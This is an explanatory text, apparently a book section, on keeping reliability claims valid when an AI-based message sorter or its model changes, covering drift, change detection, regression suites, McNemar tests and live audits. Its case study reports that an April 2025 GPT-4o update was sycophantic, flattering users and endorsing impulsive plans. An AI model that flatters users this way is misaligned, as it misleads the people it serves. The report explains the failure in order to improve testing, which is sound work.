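A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Editing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. The team can store the fingerprints with the test result, the exact model name, the settings and the test dates. The live program can recalculate the fingerprints whenever it starts and warn the team if any differ from the stored ones.

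Changes that look harmless belong in the record too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop their agents worked on. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%, a statistically significant drop. Two other models showed no significant change.

A change in the mail, often called *drift*, can invalidate the claim even if the sorter stays the same. If messages about the new product make up 2% of the mail, the 299 passes provide no evidence about them. The sorter might misroute them all, so the upper bound on the misrouting rate for all mail rises from 1% to about 3%, even if the other 98% is the same as before.

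### Changes that nobody announces

A team that rents its model can send it the same short request every hour and check whether the reply changes, because it can't fingerprint the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this with 189 rented models for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and looked for unusually large jumps.

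They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. None affected the 19 models they accessed through OpenAI. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't answer, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per model per year. At that rate, a model has about a one in five chance of changing during the quarter that the team's claim covers.

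Hourly checks that use token probabilities to detect changes in a model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the models reachable through one large marketplace reported those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It looks for requests on which two tokens are almost tied at a low temperature, because even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each one appears. The method is therefore less suitable for models whose temperature users can't lower.

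A probe reveals that something changed, but not whether the sorter got worse. To find that out, the team has to run test cases.

### The regression suite

A *regression* is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. A *regression suite* is a set of cases that the component already handles and that the team reruns after every change. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for such a suite, so that any drop signals a problem. It keeps these suites separate from capability suites, which start with a low pass rate and measure progress on difficult tasks. Once an agent passes most of a capability suite, those cases can move into the regression suite.

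The sorter's regression suite could contain the original 20 messages, every past failure the team has fixed, and some borderline messages. If they all pass, the change hasn't caused an obvious failure on any of them. This gives no bound on the failure rate, because the cases are not a random sample. A suite without messages about the new product would also pass even if version 15 misrouted every message about that product.

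A failure can be much more informative than a pass. Suppose a message passed 50 runs in a row on the old version, then fails three of five runs on the new one. Even if its failure rate had been 5.8%, the upper bound after 50 passes, this would happen less than once in 500 tries. A single failure anywhere in the suite is weaker evidence, because it can easily occur when the sorter hasn't changed. If each of 200 cases fails on average once in 1,000 runs, about 18% of suite runs will include at least one failure.

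### Comparing two versions on the same cases

To find out whether version 15 is worse than version 14, the team can run both on the same messages and look only at those whose result changed, because messages that both versions route correctly or both misroute don't help to tell them apart. If the versions are equally good, each change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. This is the idea behind *McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

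If all $k$ changes are in the same direction, the two-sided p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good versions, is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

Five changes give 6.3% and six give 3.1%, so it takes six to fall below the usual 5% threshold. If some changes go the other way, it takes more:

| Changes in one direction | Changes in the other | Two-sided p-value |
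|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 7.0% |
| 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% |

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) provides an example of the fourth row, in which a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. The test ignores the other 11 because their results did not change. These p-values are exact. An approximation is accurate enough when there are more changes, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to an approximation at 25 changes.

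A team that decides in advance to look only for a decline can use a one-sided test, which needs five changes instead of six. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. They compared several set-ups of one small Llama model on 25,282 test questions:

| Change to the set-up | Results that changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
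|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Different serving software | 2.8% | +0.1 |
| Older chips | 2.7% | +0.1 |
| Model in 8-bit numbers | 8.7% | 0.0 |
| Attention calculations and their stored data in 8-bit numbers | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| Model weights in 4-bit numbers | 12.6% | −1.7 |

Only the last two declines were statistically significant. The two 8-bit set-ups changed almost the same share of results, but only one made the model less accurate, so counting changes without checking whether results got better or worse would be misleading.

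A small suite can detect only a drastic decline. If version 14 passes all 20 cases, version 15 has to fail at least six before the two-sided test shows a significant difference. A version that misroutes 10% of messages would fail that many only about 1% of the time. Finding no significant difference on 20 cases is therefore almost no evidence that the new version is as good.

The team should also run version 14 again instead of relying on its old results. If the team chose the cases because version 14 had passed them, any change from those results would be a new failure, so even an unchanged sorter might seem to have declined.

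Kübler and colleagues suggest removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness and found 5,604 whose result never varied. Dropping these cut the set by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The remaining questions all have unstable results and aren't a representative sample, so the team can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

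### Two releases that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before the release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run safety tests and automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts had also tried the model by hand, and a small share of users had compared it with the old one.

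OpenAI's automated results looked good and users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release it. The comparison with users may even have favoured sycophancy, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

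OpenAI recognized the problem after two days of monitoring and user feedback. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Anthropic had a similar experience a year later with Claude Code, its programming agent. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction limiting most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25 words to the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every request). According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations the company ran.

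Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since early March, initially because of other changes. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points and 10% of results changed between versions, a one-sided test needs about 690 cases to detect it 80% of the time, according to Kübler and colleagues' formula.

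One of the earlier faults made the agent discard its previous reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. An unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public, to run a broad test suite for each model after every prompt change, and to release riskier changes gradually.

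### Auditing live messages

Users found both problems, but complaints are a poor measure of a failure rate. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. When faults in its servers made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

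The sorter's team can get better evidence by drawing 100 live messages at random each week and having a person choose the right queue without seeing the sorter's answer. The results accumulate as long as the version and the mail stay the same. After three weeks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0%. After a year with 26 failures in 5,200 audits, it is 0.69%. That sorter's failure rate is probably about 0.5%, so it would have failed the original 299-case plan most of the time. The year of audits nevertheless shows that it meets the limit. The team should choose the dates for calculating these bounds in advance, or use a sequential test. If people miss some failures, the bound needs the same correction as for any other grader.

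Evidence has to be collected from zero for each new version. Random audits would also collect urgent messages too slowly. They would include about two a week, so collecting 2,995 would take almost 29 years.

A cumulative bound can hide a recent decline, because thousands of old passes outweigh a few new failures. The team therefore also needs an alarm, with a false alarm rate that it has calculated in advance. Suppose it investigates whenever at least three of the week's 100 audited messages turn out to be misrouted:

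| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 71 weeks |
| 1% | 7.9% | 13 weeks |
| 2% | 32% | 3 weeks |
| 5% | 88% | just over 1 week |

If the team considers a 0.5% failure rate acceptable, this rule produces a false alarm about once every 16 months. At that rate, an alarm after any single failure would go off in 39% of weeks, and people would soon ignore it. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from week to week and usually detects a small, lasting increase in the failure rate sooner than separate weekly counts.

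### How much evidence carries over

The safest assumption is that no earlier passes count towards a new version, so version 15 needs its own 299. The team can do better if it measures how much the two versions differ. Version 15 can fail only where version 14 also failed or where the change made a correct answer wrong, so

$$p_{15} \le p_{14} + d,$$

where $d$ is the share of messages that version 14 routes correctly and version 15 misroutes.

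Suppose version 14 has passed 600 random messages. The team then runs both versions on 10,000 new random messages, and people check only those on which the two disagree. They find five that version 15 got wrong. If the 5% chance of error is split equally between the two bounds, version 14's failure rate, $p_{14}$, is at most 0.61%, and the share of messages on which the versions disagree and version 15 is wrong, $d$, is at most 0.12%. Version 15's failure rate is therefore below 0.73%. This calculation requires the same mix of messages in both tests, and the method saves labelling only if the versions seldom disagree.

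Without such a comparison, the team has to rely on its belief that the new version is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to that belief. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as 11%, because the assessor's doubts allow for a system that always fails. After ten passes the figure is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. Further passes never bring it below 0.1%.

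They also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly no worse. The changes might have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the tests but still fails in use. In one of their examples, after 10,000 passes, the ordinary calculation gives an expected failure rate of 0.8 in 10,000, while the least favourable case gives 1.4 in 10,000.

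The reason for expecting an improvement therefore matters. Salako and colleagues give the example of an independent safety monitor, which leaves the old system in place and should only reduce the number of dangerous failures. The equivalent for the sorter is a fixed rule that sends a copy of any message containing "gas leak" to the urgent queue, whatever the model decides. If the rule works as intended, it can't make the sorter miss an urgent message it would otherwise have caught, so the old bound on missed urgent messages still holds. Adding the same instruction to the prompt doesn't guarantee this.
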